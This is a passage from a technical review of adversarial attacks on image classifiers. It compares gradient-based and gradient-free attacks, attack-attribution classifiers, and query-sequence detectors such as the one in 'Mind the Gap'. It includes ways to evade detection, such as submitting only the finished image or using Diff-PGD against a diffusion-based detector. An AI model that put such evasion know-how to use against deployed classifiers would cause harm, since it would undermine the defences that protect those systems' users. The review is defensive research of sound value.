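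The image can also make two perturbations point in similar directions. A pure white pixel can't get brighter, so an attack can only darken it or leave it alone. If a tenth of an image's values are at this limit, two patterns of random signs will have an expected cosine of about 0.026 after the software clips out-of-range values. That is ten times the standard deviation for random directions, even though neither pattern depends on the model. A fair baseline therefore has to use noise with the same smoothness on the same image.

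Two perturbations can also have a cosine far above chance and still overlap only slightly. If their cosine is 0.31, the part of one that lies along the other has 31% of its length but only about 10% of its squared length (0.31² ≈ 0.10), and the other 90% is at right angles. When both perturbations change every pixel value by exactly ε, a cosine of 0.31 means that their signs agree at 65.5% of the pixel values, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) calls this share of matching signs Hamming similarity and uses it to compare estimated gradients with true ones.

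The cosine also gives the same weight to changes that help the attack and changes that don't. In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) used explanation methods such as SHAP, which assigns each input feature a weight for or against a given label, to check which altered features supported the wrong answer in malware and image classifiers. On average per model, 36% of the alterations supported the original, correct label. SHAP's weights are approximations, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, two attacks could have a modest cosine even if they agree on all the changes that matter, or they could agree mostly on changes that do nothing.

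### Cosines measured on real networks

The most detailed measurements come from a 2023 experiment on 200 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 20 classes, and 270 source networks. The researchers ran five attacks to test whether perturbations contain features that people can recognize: the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, Square and One-pixel. They suspected that noise usually hides these features, so they averaged the perturbations that an attack produced for the same image on many networks. In another version, they also ran the attack on many copies of the image with Gaussian noise added, which gave them about ten times as many perturbations to average.

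They then computed the cosine similarity between two attacks' perturbations of the same image, using only pixels inside the outline of the labelled object, and averaged it over all 200 images. They also let pixel values go outside the range from black to white, which avoids the artificial agreement described above.

| Perturbations compared | Range of average cosines between attacks |
|---|---|
| From one network | 0.13 to 0.31 |
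| Averaged over networks | 0.40 to 0.58 |
| Averaged over networks, with noise added to the images | 0.43 to 0.64 |

These figures almost certainly include only the three gradient-based attacks, because they are averages over 200 images and the other two attacks were run on far fewer. For Square, each finished picture averaged about 27,000 perturbations and took about five hours on a graphics card, so the researchers ran it on 40 images. One-pixel took about 80 hours per picture, and they ran it on ten. For these two attacks, the evidence of similarity is visual. Their averaged perturbations, like those of the gradient-based attacks, look like a faint negative of the object in the photograph.

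In the examples in *NCIS* (2021), however, Square's noise looks structured in a way that PGD's does not. The paper's method, which smooths perturbations out of an image before classification, did worse against Square than simpler image transformations did, and *NCIS* attributes this to the unfamiliar structure. These examples are compatible with the 2023 experiment, because *NCIS* shows single perturbations and the experiment shows averages of thousands. The 2023 researchers also changed Square to start from a blank perturbation rather than its usual stripes, which removed one visible difference.

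The low figures for a single network matter even without a gradient-free attack among them. BIM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool all compute exact gradients, yet no pair of them had an average cosine above 0.31. Their different measures of size explain only a small part of this. If a gradient's components follow a normal distribution, its cosine with its own pattern of signs is 0.80, so switching from an L2 step to an L-infinity step would by itself leave the two perturbations quite similar. The rest probably comes from curvature, different wrong labels and different stopping points. (The Carlini-Wagner attack in the experiment had to produce a confident mistake, for example, unlike DeepFool.)

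A cosine of 0.15 between PGD and Square perturbations, if someone measured it, would have to be compared with the cosines within each family. Gradient-based attacks differ from one another by as much, so that value alone would not show that the two families find different perturbations.

Two other kinds of measurement don't show whether perturbations point the same way or whether the same inputs fail. The first is Du and colleagues' cosine of 0.395 for ZOO, which compares estimated gradients with true gradients. An attack takes many steps between its first gradient and its finished perturbation. The second is perturbation size. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which introduced Boundary, scored attacks by the squared size of their perturbations. On ResNet-50 the score was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ for Boundary, 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini-Wagner. Boundary's perturbations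 were only about 15% longer than DeepFool's and were shorter than Carlini-Wagner's, even though Boundary uses only the model's output labels.

Similar perturbation sizes are weak evidence of similar directions, because real networks probably have several stretches of decision boundary at about the same distance from an image. If the boundary were flat and DeepFool found the shortest way across it, a perturbation 15% longer would need a cosine of at least 1/1.15 = 0.87 with DeepFool's to cross it, which would be strong agreement between the families. But the same reasoning would predict high cosines between DeepFool and a well-tuned Carlini-Wagner attack, and the 2023 experiment found much lower ones.

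### What averaging over models changes

The averaged cosines of 0.40 to 0.64 are the most encouraging numbers in the experiment, but they answer a different question from the one a detector poses. Suppose that every perturbation, whatever the attack and whatever the model, consists of one common pattern plus a remainder that is unrelated from case to case. Let the common pattern have a share r of the squared length. Then two attacks on one model have a cosine of r. Averaging over M models keeps the common pattern and divides the squared length of the remainder by M, so the cosine becomes

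r / (r + (1 − r)/M)

With r = 0.02 and M = 270, the cosine rises from 0.02 to 0.85, so a pattern that is very weak in each perturbation can dominate the average.

The experiment suggests that the pattern is well hidden in perturbations made on a single network. The researchers scaled up perturbations made for CIFAR-10 images and asked four networks to classify them without the original images. With averaged perturbations, the networks named the original class 63% of the time for BIM, 46% for Carlini-Wagner and 21% for DeepFool. With perturbations made on one network, they were right 9% or 10% of the time, which is chance for ten classes. A detector usually protects one model and has to judge one input at a time, so it would have to find the pattern in single-network perturbations. It might still do so, since a network trained for that purpose can pick up weaker signals than an ordinary classifier,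 but the high cosines don't show that it would.

The averaged values are also lower than the formula predicts. The lowest cosine on one network is 0.13, so averaging over 270 independent networks should give about 0.98, but the highest measured value without added noise is 0.58. One possible reason is that networks trained on the same photographs share many quirks, so their remainders cancel less than those of independent networks would. Another is that some of the agreement on a single network comes from both attacks exploiting that network's quirks, and disappears in the average. Each attack may also leave its own pattern on every model, which would help classifiers tell attacks apart.

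The average would also depend on the choice of models. *RobustBlack* (2024) computed loss gradients for 1,000 ImageNet images on pairs of models and averaged the cosine similarity for each pair. Models trained to resist attacks had gradients more similar to each other's than to those of ordinary models, even across very different architectures and sizes. A pattern common to 270 mostly ordinary networks might therefore be less common among defended ones. This matters for transfer attacks, but it doesn't show how closely PGD and Square agree on either kind of model.

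Averaging perturbations supports the argument that attacks change features of the image and not just arbitrary pixels. On three networks not used to make the perturbations, accuracy was 63.3% with BIM perturbations from a single network and 13.2% with averaged ones. The part of the perturbation inside the object's outline also reduced accuracy more than the background part. With perturbations averaged over models but no added noise, the object part alone reduced accuracy from 81.8% to between 32.9% and 39.2%, depending on the attack, while the background part left it between 65.0% and 69.8%. Random noise of the same L-infinity size had almost no effect. So networks respond to the common pattern, at least for the three gradient-based attacks.

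### Whether the same inputs fail

Success rates can't show whether two attacks fool a model on the same inputs. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) tests both families on one defended malware classifier. Gradient-based attacks succeeded on 31.2% to 37.2% of samples, while the gradient-free attacks Square and HopSkipJump succeeded on 24.3% and 18.7%. If one attack succeeds on 31.2% of samples and another on 24.3%, both could succeed on anywhere from zero to 24.3% of samples, with 7.6% expected if their successes were independent.

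A better measure uses the smallest perturbation with which each attack succeeds on each image. Spearman's rank correlation replaces the sizes with ranks, from the easiest image to the hardest, and equals

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of images and d is the difference between an image's two ranks. Suppose one attack needs perturbations of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08 for five images, and a stronger attack needs 0.004, 0.012, 0.009, 0.020 and 0.031. The second and third images swap places, so Σd² = 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The second attack succeeds with much smaller changes, but that doesn't affect the result, because only the order counts.

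Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, computed this correlation between FGSM and five other attacks. They used three networks and 10,000 validation images from each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The other attacks were PGD, BIM, Carlini-Wagner, L-BFGS and JSMA. L-BFGS searches for a small perturbation with a general-purpose optimiser, and JSMA uses derivatives to choose a few influential pixels. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results.

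| Attack compared with FGSM | VGG-19 | ResNeXt | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.840 | 0.849 | 0.951 |
| BIM | 0.871 | 0.866 | 0.950 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.869 | 0.820 | 0.945 |
| L-BFGS | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.938 |
| JSMA | 0.838 | 0.852 | 0.901 |

On CIFAR-100 the correlations for ResNeXt and DenseNet were between 0.90 and 0.93, and PGD reached 0.947 on VGG-19.

The correlations differ more between networks than between attacks. PGD repeats FGSM's step, while JSMA changes only a few pixels, yet on VGG-19 their correlations with FGSM are practically the same. This suggests that the ranking depends mainly on the image and the network, and much less on how the attack searches. If so, a gradient-free attack should produce a similar ranking. The results don't test this because every attack in the table is gradient-based, although Raina and Gales describe some as very different from FGSM.

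They also trained a network to predict which clean images are easy to attack. They trained it on the sizes of FGSM perturbations for three models, then tested it on the sizes of PGD perturbations, including those for a fourth model it had not seen. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of flagged images that are easy to attack with the share of easy-to-attack images that are flagged, and has a maximum of 1. The network scored 0.777 on CIFAR-10 and 0.893 on CIFAR-100. Flagging images on which the three known models had low confidence did almost as well, scoring 0.754 and 0.871. For images that are hard to attack, the network did much better than confidence but still poorly, scoring 0.048 and 0.233.

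This knowledge carries over from one attack to another, but it concerns the clean image. An image can be easy to attack without having been attacked, so a detector that treated such images as suspicious would raise false alarms on every clean photograph near a decision boundary.

Other work suggests that vulnerability depends partly on the input, though it doesn't directly compare gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (2021) ran 40 attacks and counted how many succeeded on each image. Some images were sensitive to almost all of them. When only half the attacks succeed on an image, however, the count doesn't show whether those attacks are mostly from one family. Karunanayake, Silva and colleagues, in *Quantifying and Exploiting Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that inputs tend to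 be more vulnerable when few components of their clipped loss gradient are zero, and used this to select inputs for black-box attacks. A gradient can therefore help predict which inputs a black-box attack will succeed on, but that attack may itself be a gradient-based transfer attack.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) reports a similar pattern across differently trained networks. Switching to a different attack changed the scale of their measured vulnerability but hardly changed the shape of the curves. This adds only a little evidence of shared structure, because the same network could be weakest against two attacks even if those attacks succeed most easily on different images.

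One result suggests that the families may favour different inputs. *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (2023) attacks models that judge whether two pieces of compiled code do the same thing. It compares GCAM, a gradient-guided white-box attack, with Spatial Greedy, a black-box search. Spatial Greedy matched or beat GCAM, and the paper hypothesises that it works better on pairs of functions that are already fairly similar. If so, the two attacks' rankings of inputs would differ systematically. However, the cause may be specific to code. GCAM has to round its changes to real instructions, which can spoil a good direction, and this problem is much smaller for images.

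There may be no published measurement of the cosine or the rank correlation between a gradient-based and a gradient-free attack on the same model, even in work from 2025 and 2026. Papers that run both kinds of attack tend to report success rates, average perturbation sizes and numbers of queries, none of which can replace either measurement.

### A direct comparison

A fairly simple experiment would settle whether the perturbations point the same way and the same inputs fail. It needs one model, perhaps 1,000 images that the model classifies correctly, and attacks with the same goal and the same measure of perturbation size. PGD, SPSA and Square can all use an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Each should target the same wrong label and use all its allowed steps or queries, because stopping at the first success would change the perturbations. A second comparison could use two minimum-distance attacks,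 Carlini-Wagner and the L2 form of HopSkipJump. Running both comparisons on an undefended model and an adversarially trained one would also test whether gradient-based and gradient-free attacks agree more when the gradient changes little within the perturbation budget.

The cosine between PGD and Square would mean little alone, so the experiment needs several reference values.

| Comparison for the cosine | What it measures |
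|---|---|
| PGD with two random starts | How repeatable PGD's perturbation is |
| Square with two random seeds | How repeatable Square's perturbation is |
| PGD and SPSA | Agreement when the gradient-free attack estimates a gradient |
| PGD and Square | Agreement when it does not |
| PGD on one image and Square on another | Agreement that does not depend on the image |
| PGD and Square with coin flips | Agreement due to the budget, the blocks and the limits of pixel values |

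The last comparison uses the matched random noise. Square normally keeps a new block of colour only if it raises the loss. Keeping or rejecting each block by coin flip instead produces noise with the same kinds of blocks and the same maximum change per pixel, but no information about the model.

Two runs of a random search may differ greatly, so repeatability matters. *Square Attack* (2019) repeated its experiments with ten random seeds and found that failure rates on 1,000 ImageNet images hardly changed. The overall success rate is therefore stable, but the attack could still find a different perturbation each time.

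A simple correction separates this randomness from real disagreement. Suppose each run consists of a fixed part that the attack always finds plus an unrelated random part. The cosine between two runs of the same attack is then the fixed part's share of the squared length. If this cosine is 0.5 for PGD and 0.08 for Square, the highest expected cosine between the two attacks is √(0.5 × 0.08) = 0.2. A measured cosine of 0.18 would look low but would mean that the fixed parts have a cosine of 0.9. The 2023 experiment ran Square 100 times for each of 40 images on each network, so its data could provide much of what this correction needs without new Square runs.

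Even a perfect match between the fixed parts might be of limited use to a detector, because a detector has to work from a single run rather than the average, so the uncorrected cosine is worth reporting too. It is also worth comparing the perturbations' effects on the model, since changes to different pixels can change the same feature. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* treats a network's logits, the raw scores it gives to each class, as a description of an input and measures how strongly the logits of two inputs correlate. Applying this measure to a PGD perturbation and a Square perturbation, each fed to the network without the image, could show agreement that the pixel cosine misses.

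To measure the rank correlation, the experimenter would run each attack at a series of perturbation budgets and record the smallest budget at which it succeeds on each image. Square needs a high query limit, or the recorded budget will partly reflect bad luck in its random search. With 1,000 images, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so even moderate agreement would be easy to distinguish from chance.

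It would be harder to show that the agreement has anything to do with attacks. An image on which the model barely prefers the right label will be easy for PGD, for Square and quite possibly for random noise. The experiment should therefore also record the model's margin, which is the gap between its scores for the right label and the runner-up, and the smallest amount of random noise that changes the answer. A partial correlation removes the contribution of such a third ranking. If PGD and Square correlate at 0.85 with each other and at 0.80 with the margin, the partial correlation is

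(0.85 − 0.80²) / (1 − 0.80²) = 0.58

In that case, how hard each image is for the model to classify would not fully explain the agreement between the two attacks. If the result were close to zero, we would learn nothing about adversarial examples from a rank correlation of 0.85 that we couldn't already learn from the model's scores on clean images.

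## Traces that tell attacks apart

Researchers have tested whether a classifier can tell PGD perturbations from Square perturbations, though there may be no published cosine similarity between the two. Identifying the attack that produced an adversarial image is called attribution. Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, pursued it because an attacker's tools can help identify the attacker, which is also why security analysts study malware. The results show how readily a detector could learn traces specific to one attack instead of structure that attacks share.

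The main studies date from 2021 to 2023 and tested attacks on undefended image classifiers, so their results are early. Newer work on inferring an opponent's characteristics, such as *SHERLOC* (2026), still cites some of these studies.

### Estimating the perturbation

A defender has the adversarial image but not the original, so the perturbation is buried under a much stronger picture. Most attribution methods try to dig it out first:

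1. Reconstruct the clean image as well as possible from the adversarial one.
2. Subtract the reconstruction from the adversarial image. The residual is an estimate of the perturbation, mixed with any detail that the reconstruction lost.
3. Train a classifier to name the attack from the residual.

Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, measured how much access to the perturbation helps a classifier identify the attack. The six classes were PGD, DeepFool, the L2 and L-infinity forms of Carlini-Wagner, a patch attack (which changes only a small square of the image), and clean images. On CIFAR-10, a classifier given only the image was 57.5% accurate. Adding the true perturbation as a second input raised accuracy to 94.2%, and using an estimated perturbation instead gave the same result.

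The estimate worked less well on tiny-ImageNet, whose images are more varied. The table gives the percentage of each class that was classified correctly.

| Class | Image alone | Image and true perturbation | Image and estimated perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62.5 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| PGD | 88.7 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DeepFool | 53.2 | 64.0 | 75.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 28.0 | 96.4 | 66.3 |
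| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 24.2 | 92.7 | 57.7 |
| Patch | 73.8 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| All | 59.4 | 95.7 | 85.5 |

The five attacks leave different traces even though they all compute gradients and so give the attacker the same information. If a classifier can also separate PGD from a gradient-free attack, that alone won't show that access to gradients caused the difference in their traces.

In the DeepFool row, the estimated perturbation does better than the true one. This can happen because Souri and colleagues trained the reconstruction network and the attack classifier together. The reconstruction network could therefore learn to leave in the residual whatever helps identify the attack, whether or not the residual resembles the real perturbation. For the same reason, the matching 94.2% figures on CIFAR-10 don't prove that the method recovers perturbations accurately.

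Its reconstructions remove much of the attack's effect. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 classified 2.1% of PGD images correctly before reconstruction and 90.9% after. On tiny-ImageNet, accuracy rose only from 0.3% to 37.8%, which may explain why the residuals were less useful there.

The results on clean images are the most relevant to detection. On tiny-ImageNet the classifier recognised 99.7% of clean images from their residuals, and on CIFAR-10 it recognised all of them, compared with 12% from the image alone. So it hardly ever raised a false alarm and caught nearly all PGD and patch images, but it had trained on every attack in the test.

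### PGD against Square

Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, included a gradient-free attack, Square. They raised the possibility that no classifier could tell its perturbations from those of PGD run with the same budget on the same network. Their 17 attack classes were FGSM, PGD with an L-infinity budget, PGD with an L2 budget and Square, each at four budgets, plus a patch attack. All the attacks targeted one ResNet-50, on photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

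Given the true perturbations, a classifier correctly identified both the attack and its budget for 99.4% of 52,283 test examples, making about 300 errors. Even if all those errors were on Square perturbations, it would still have classified more than 97% of the Square perturbations correctly. PGD and Square used the same L-infinity budgets, so perturbation size can't explain how the classifier told them apart. This is the clearest evidence that gradient-based and gradient-free attacks do not converge on the same perturbation.

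It is less clear what distinguished Square from the other attacks. A classifier could learn to recognise Square's blocks of uniform colour without learning anything about the network under attack. The result shows that the perturbations look different, but they might still change the same features of the image.

In the same study, PGD and Square produced similar distributions of wrong labels for each class at every budget, which is some evidence for a common effect. Nicholson and Emanuele checked this because their classifier might have been using the wrong labels to tell the attacks apart, for example if PGD tended to turn fish into aeroplanes and Square turned them into lorries. The network's decision boundaries seem to determine which wrong class an image ends up in, whichever attack moves it. The similarity in labels is only weak evidence of shared features, because two attacks could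 push an image into the nearest wrong class by different routes.

The task is harder without the true perturbation. The classifier was 54.84% accurate when given only the adversarial images, and its accuracy varied a lot between training runs. The best estimate of the perturbation came from JPEG compression, which discards fine detail that people hardly notice, including much of the perturbation. The classifier was 85.05% accurate when given the "fingerprint" left by subtracting the compressed image from the adversarial one. Compressed sensing, a more elaborate method that reconstructs an image from a sample of its pixels, gave an accuracy of only 55.39%.

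Most of the errors with JPEG fingerprints were at small budgets. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four smaller L2 budgets for PGD, accuracy with the fingerprints fell to 72.11%, while accuracy with the true perturbations was still 97.18%.

### Thirteen attacks and three families

Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *PRAT*, covered the widest range of attacks, running 13 on ImageNet photographs against three networks and collecting over 180,000 adversarial images. Their system rebuilds the clean image with a network that combines layers for small neighbourhoods of pixels with layers for relations between distant parts of the picture. It then passes the adversarial image and the residual (the difference between the adversarial and rebuilt images) to a classifier.

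The system identified the attack correctly 80.14% of the time, compared with 73.20% for the same type of classifier using only the image. It identified the attack's family 84.72% of the time, barely more than the image-only classifier's 84.21%.

That family score looks like a direct test of whether gradient-based and gradient-free attacks leave different traces, but the families don't correspond to that distinction. In the text of *PRAT* they are:

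- gradient-based: FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and NewtonFool (which lowers the probability of the original label by gradient descent)
- decision-based: Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, salt-and-pepper noise, contrast reduction and Boundary
- universal: two methods that compute a single perturbation to fool the network on many images

Four of the five decision-based attacks are ordinary image distortions. Blurring a photograph until the label changes is technically an attack that uses only the model's outputs, but it doesn't search for a good direction as Boundary or HopSkipJump does. The system identified these four almost perfectly, which shows that it can recognise blur and noise. The universal attacks in the same study are white-box methods, so they are not a gradient-free family.

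A table in *PRAT* also sorts the attacks differently from the text. It labels both kinds of noise and the blur as gradient-based, which leaves only contrast reduction and Boundary in the decision-based family. This affects how good the 84.72% result is, because always answering "gradient-based" would be right for 6 of the 13 attacks (46% of the images) under the text's labels, but for 9 of them (69%) under the table's.

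Boundary is the only gradient-free attack in the set that optimises its perturbation. It overlapped the most with other attacks in a plot of what the classifier had learned. Ambati and colleagues attribute the overlap to the attack's random walk, which doesn't always leave a specific pattern.

The family errors suggest that the system confuses the families in both directions. Boundary accounts for one thirteenth of the test images (7.7%), but the system chose the wrong family for 15.3% of images, so at least about half of the errors involve other attacks. Most of these are probably gradient-based images, because the noise, blur and universal attacks are easy to identify. The two families therefore seem hardest to tell apart when the attacks are optimised.

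Ambati and colleagues also held out some attacks, retrained the system on the others and tested whether it could identify the family of the unseen ones. Its accuracy was 57.2%. Random guessing among three equally common families would give 33%, but always choosing the same family could score much higher if most of the held-out attacks belonged to it. The drop from 84.72% suggests that the system had mainly learned the traces of particular attacks and inferred the family from them.

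### Why some attacks are hard to tell apart

The attacks that *PRAT*'s system confused most were Boundary, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and NewtonFool. All four produce very small perturbations, although Boundary is gradient-free and the other three are gradient-based. Perturbation size and the attack's aim may therefore explain the confusions better than access to gradients.

In *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense* (2024), Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli ran 12 attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images and described each perturbation with four measures of size and eight of image quality. They then clustered the perturbations without using attack labels. On one of their two networks, Boundary and HopSkipJump were grouped with Elastic Net, a gradient-based relative of Carlini-Wagner. ZOO was mostly grouped with DeepFool, and FGSM, BIM and PGD formed a third group. The first two groups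 each mix gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, but every attack in them seeks a small perturbation, while the third contains only fixed-budget attacks.

The evidence for these groups is limited. Only Boundary and HopSkipJump were clearly grouped together on both networks, and Puccetti and colleagues concluded that there was no reliable way to group attacks, so defences are better tested against a broad set of them. Their measures also describe the size and visibility of a change but reveal little about its direction.

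They also recorded how often MagNet, a detector that flags images its autoencoder reconstructs poorly, caught each attack.

| Attack | Uses gradients | Caught by MagNet |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Yes | 99% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Yes | 73% |
| HopSkipJump | No | 23% |
| Boundary | No | 21% |
| Elastic Net | Yes | 10% |
| ZOO | No | 6% |
| DeepFool | Yes | 3% |

Gradient-based attacks appear at both ends of the table. Carlini-Wagner is high for an attack that minimises distance, probably because Puccetti and colleagues required it to produce confident mistakes, which takes a larger change. The settings varied between attacks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the change's size, but it gives no sign that MagNet responds to the use of gradients.

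A classifier may confuse two attacks because their perturbations are alike, or because the perturbations differ but are too faint to recover from the image. Experiments with the true perturbation can separate these explanations. In the tiny-ImageNet results of Souri and colleagues, the classifier correctly identified the L2 form of Carlini-Wagner 66.3% of the time with the estimated perturbation and 96.4% with the true one. Nicholson and Emanuele saw a similar gap for PGD with small L2 budgets. In both cases, the true perturbation contained a trace of the attack that was lost in estimation. DeepFool on tiny-ImageNet is an exception, since the classifier often failed even with the true perturbation.

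*PRAT*'s system worked only with estimates of the perturbations, so the Boundary attack's overlap with gradient-based attacks may only reflect how faint its perturbations are. Size made a large difference for FGSM, where the system recognised 74.9% of images at a perturbation budget of 2 (out of 255) and 94.5% at a budget of 16.

Size is only part of the explanation. Dotter and colleagues trained classifiers to tell from an adversarial image alone whether FGSM, DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner had produced it. For L2 attacks on a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, the classifiers recognised 99% of FGSM images, 78% of DeepFool images and 57% of Carlini-Wagner images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the order was reversed, with 56% for FGSM, 65% for DeepFool and 99% for Carlini-Wagner. A digit on a plain black background has little texture to hide a faint pattern, so which traces are visible may depend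 on the kind of image.

A better test would use the true perturbations from Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, Boundary and HopSkipJump, all rescaled to the same L2 size. These attacks have the same aim, so if a classifier could still distinguish the gradient-based pair from the gradient-free pair, even for attacks it wasn't trained on, that would show that access to gradients leaves its own trace.

### How a trace can hide a common part

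Successful attribution doesn't rule out a common structure. Two perturbations can be nearly identical and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose someone takes a PGD perturbation for a CIFAR-10 image and stamps a fixed pattern of pluses and minuses onto 30 of its 3,072 values. About half of the 30 will already have the right sign, so only 15 or so change. If every value has the same size, the cosine between the stamped and unstamped perturbations is

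1 − 2 × 15/3,072 ≈ 0.99

Yet a classifier that knows the 30-sign pattern will almost never confuse stamped and unstamped perturbations. If the signs are independent, an unstamped perturbation matches all 30 by chance about once in a billion times. Attribution accuracy therefore measures how easily two attacks can be told apart, and is only weak evidence of how much of the perturbation they share.

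An attack's recognisable trace is a problem for a detector even if attacks share a lot of structure. If the trace separates the training attack from clean images better than the shared structure does, training favours the trace, as it would with FGSM's fixed-size changes. Training on several attacks doesn't necessarily solve this, because a large network can learn each trace separately.

Real traces can be very simple. Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, reduced each ImageNet photograph to a count of how often each pair of values occurs in neighbouring pixels. These counts discard all information about where in the picture the pixels are. A network that saw only the counts still separated clean, FGSM and PGD images with a mean average precision of 0.978, where 1 is perfect. (PGD took 8 to 16 steps,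 each as large as FGSM's single step, so the size of the change may have given much of this away.)

The same network generalised poorly to new settings. Goebel and colleagues trained it on PGD attacks with 8 and 16 steps, and it almost never confused the two. They then used it to estimate the number of steps on a test set that also included 12-step attacks. Its typical error was 3.4 steps, while always guessing 12 would have given an error of about 3.3 if the three settings were equally common. The network had learned to recognise the settings in its training data, but not how the trace changes with the number of steps.

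Traces also carry over between target networks. When Ambati and colleagues trained their system only on attacks against a ResNet-50, it correctly identified 75.41% of new attacks on that network, 73.56% on a DenseNet-121 and 69.76% on an Inception-v3. So the traces come largely from the attack algorithm rather than the weaknesses of one network. A detector that learns them might still work after the protected model is updated, but there is no particular reason to expect it to catch an attack that exploits the same weaknesses by another method.

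Attacks may also leave different traces inside the network. Souri and colleagues used the gradient of the loss with respect to each filter's parameters to measure which filters in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 were most responsible for each mistake. PGD, the L2 form of Carlini-Wagner and the patch attack mainly affected the final layers. DeepFool mainly affected earlier layers, and the L-infinity form of Carlini-Wagner affected almost all layers. This makes it less likely that every attack disturbs the network in the same way, although the different profiles could still share some deviation from clean images.

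### The trace left by queries

Attacks that query the protected model leave evidence in the sequence of inputs they send, apart from any in the adversarial image itself. HopSkipJump submits thousands of slightly altered copies of one picture, whereas an ordinary user might submit photos of a cat, a street and a plate of food. *Mind the Gap* describes a detector that looks for patterns in how each query differs from the one before.

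For three successive queries x₁, x₂ and x₃, the detector computes the cosine between the two changes, x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂. During gradient estimation, an attack often adds random nudges u₁, u₂ and u₃ to the same image. The image cancels, so the changes are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. The nudges are random, so they are almost exactly at right angles. If each has length 1, the dot product of the two changes is −1 and each change has length √2, so the cosine is

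−1 / (√2 × √2) = −0.5

For HopSkipJump, the cosine between consecutive changes in the queries peaks sharply at −0.5. It also peaks at 1 and −1, which fits the attack's binary search, since that moves back and forth along a straight line. For NES, the peak is at −0.7071, the value one gets if the attack tries each nudge in both directions, as NES usually does. The queries are then offset by u₁, −u₁ and u₂, so the changes between them are −2u₁ and u₁ + u₂, and the cosine is −2 / (2 × √2) = −0.7071. Ordinary photographs differ from one another much less regularly, so their cosines spread over a wide range.

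The detector collects the latest 256 cosines in a histogram, which a small neural network classifies as ordinary use or one of six attacks. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, it detected at least 99.42% of the query sequences from each attack, including NES, HopSkipJump and Boundary. It also detected every sequence from QEBA and SurFree, two attacks absent from its training data. SurFree is the better test of the two because it avoids gradient estimation, while QEBA estimates gradients at the decision boundary much as HopSkipJump does.

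Naming the attack was harder than detecting it. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught all the SimBA sequences but correctly named the attack in only 5.6% of them. Unlike in the stamped-pattern example, different attacks here have enough in common that the detector can catch an attack it can't name.

The false-alarm rate depends on what ordinary users send. It was zero for shuffled CIFAR-10 images and 0.03% for ImageNet, but 17.99% for consecutive film frames, which resemble each other much as an attacker's queries do.

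This trace exists only if the attacker queries the protected model. An attacker who has a copy of the model can use it to run PGD, or even a query-based attack such as Square or HopSkipJump, and submit only the finished image. An attacker who runs a transfer attack on a substitute model can do the same. Because the detector judges the sequence and not the image, it would also miss an adversarial image found by querying one service and then submitted once to another.

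## How unlike perturbations can still differ from clean data in a common way

A detector compares each input with clean data, not with other attacks. The same rule can therefore detect two attacks that leave different traces, even if their perturbations are at right angles.

Suppose each input consists of three numbers and every clean input has the form (t, 0, 0), so that all clean inputs lie on one axis. Attack A turns (5, 0, 0) into (5, 1, 0), and attack B turns it into (5, 0, 1). A model that changes its answer when the second and third numbers add up to more than 0.5 gets both wrong. The cosine between the two perturbations is 0, but both move the input off the axis.

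A linear detector trained on clean inputs and attack A learns to flag inputs whose second number is above about 0.5. The third number is always zero in the training data, so nothing there favours giving it weight, and the detector scores attack B like a clean input. A detector that measures distance from the axis gets 1 for both attacks and 0 for every clean input. Both detectors are perfect on the training data, so that data gives no reason to prefer the distance detector, even though only it generalises to attack B.

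Conversely, two attacks can make identical perturbations without producing inputs that differ from clean data. If both attacks instead add 1 to the first number, they turn (5, 0, 0) into (6, 0, 0), which is still on the axis. If clean inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, 99% of the shifted inputs land where clean inputs also occur. No detector that sees only the input can pick these out, because they are ordinary inputs that the model gets wrong.

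Something close to this happens with real images. Wang and colleagues tested EPSAD, a detector that relies on a diffusion model (a type of image generator), against Diff-PGD, an attack that uses a diffusion model to keep its images realistic. EPSAD's AUROC was 0.15, far below chance, so it usually scored the adversarial images as less suspicious than the clean ones. The attack had probably moved them towards the kind of image a diffusion model typically generates.

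Another weakness of distance from clean data is that harmless noise also increases it. In the three-number example, random noise of length 1 typically moves a clean point about 0.82 away from the axis. Natural images probably vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values, so nearly all of the noise added to a photograph moves it away from clean data.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

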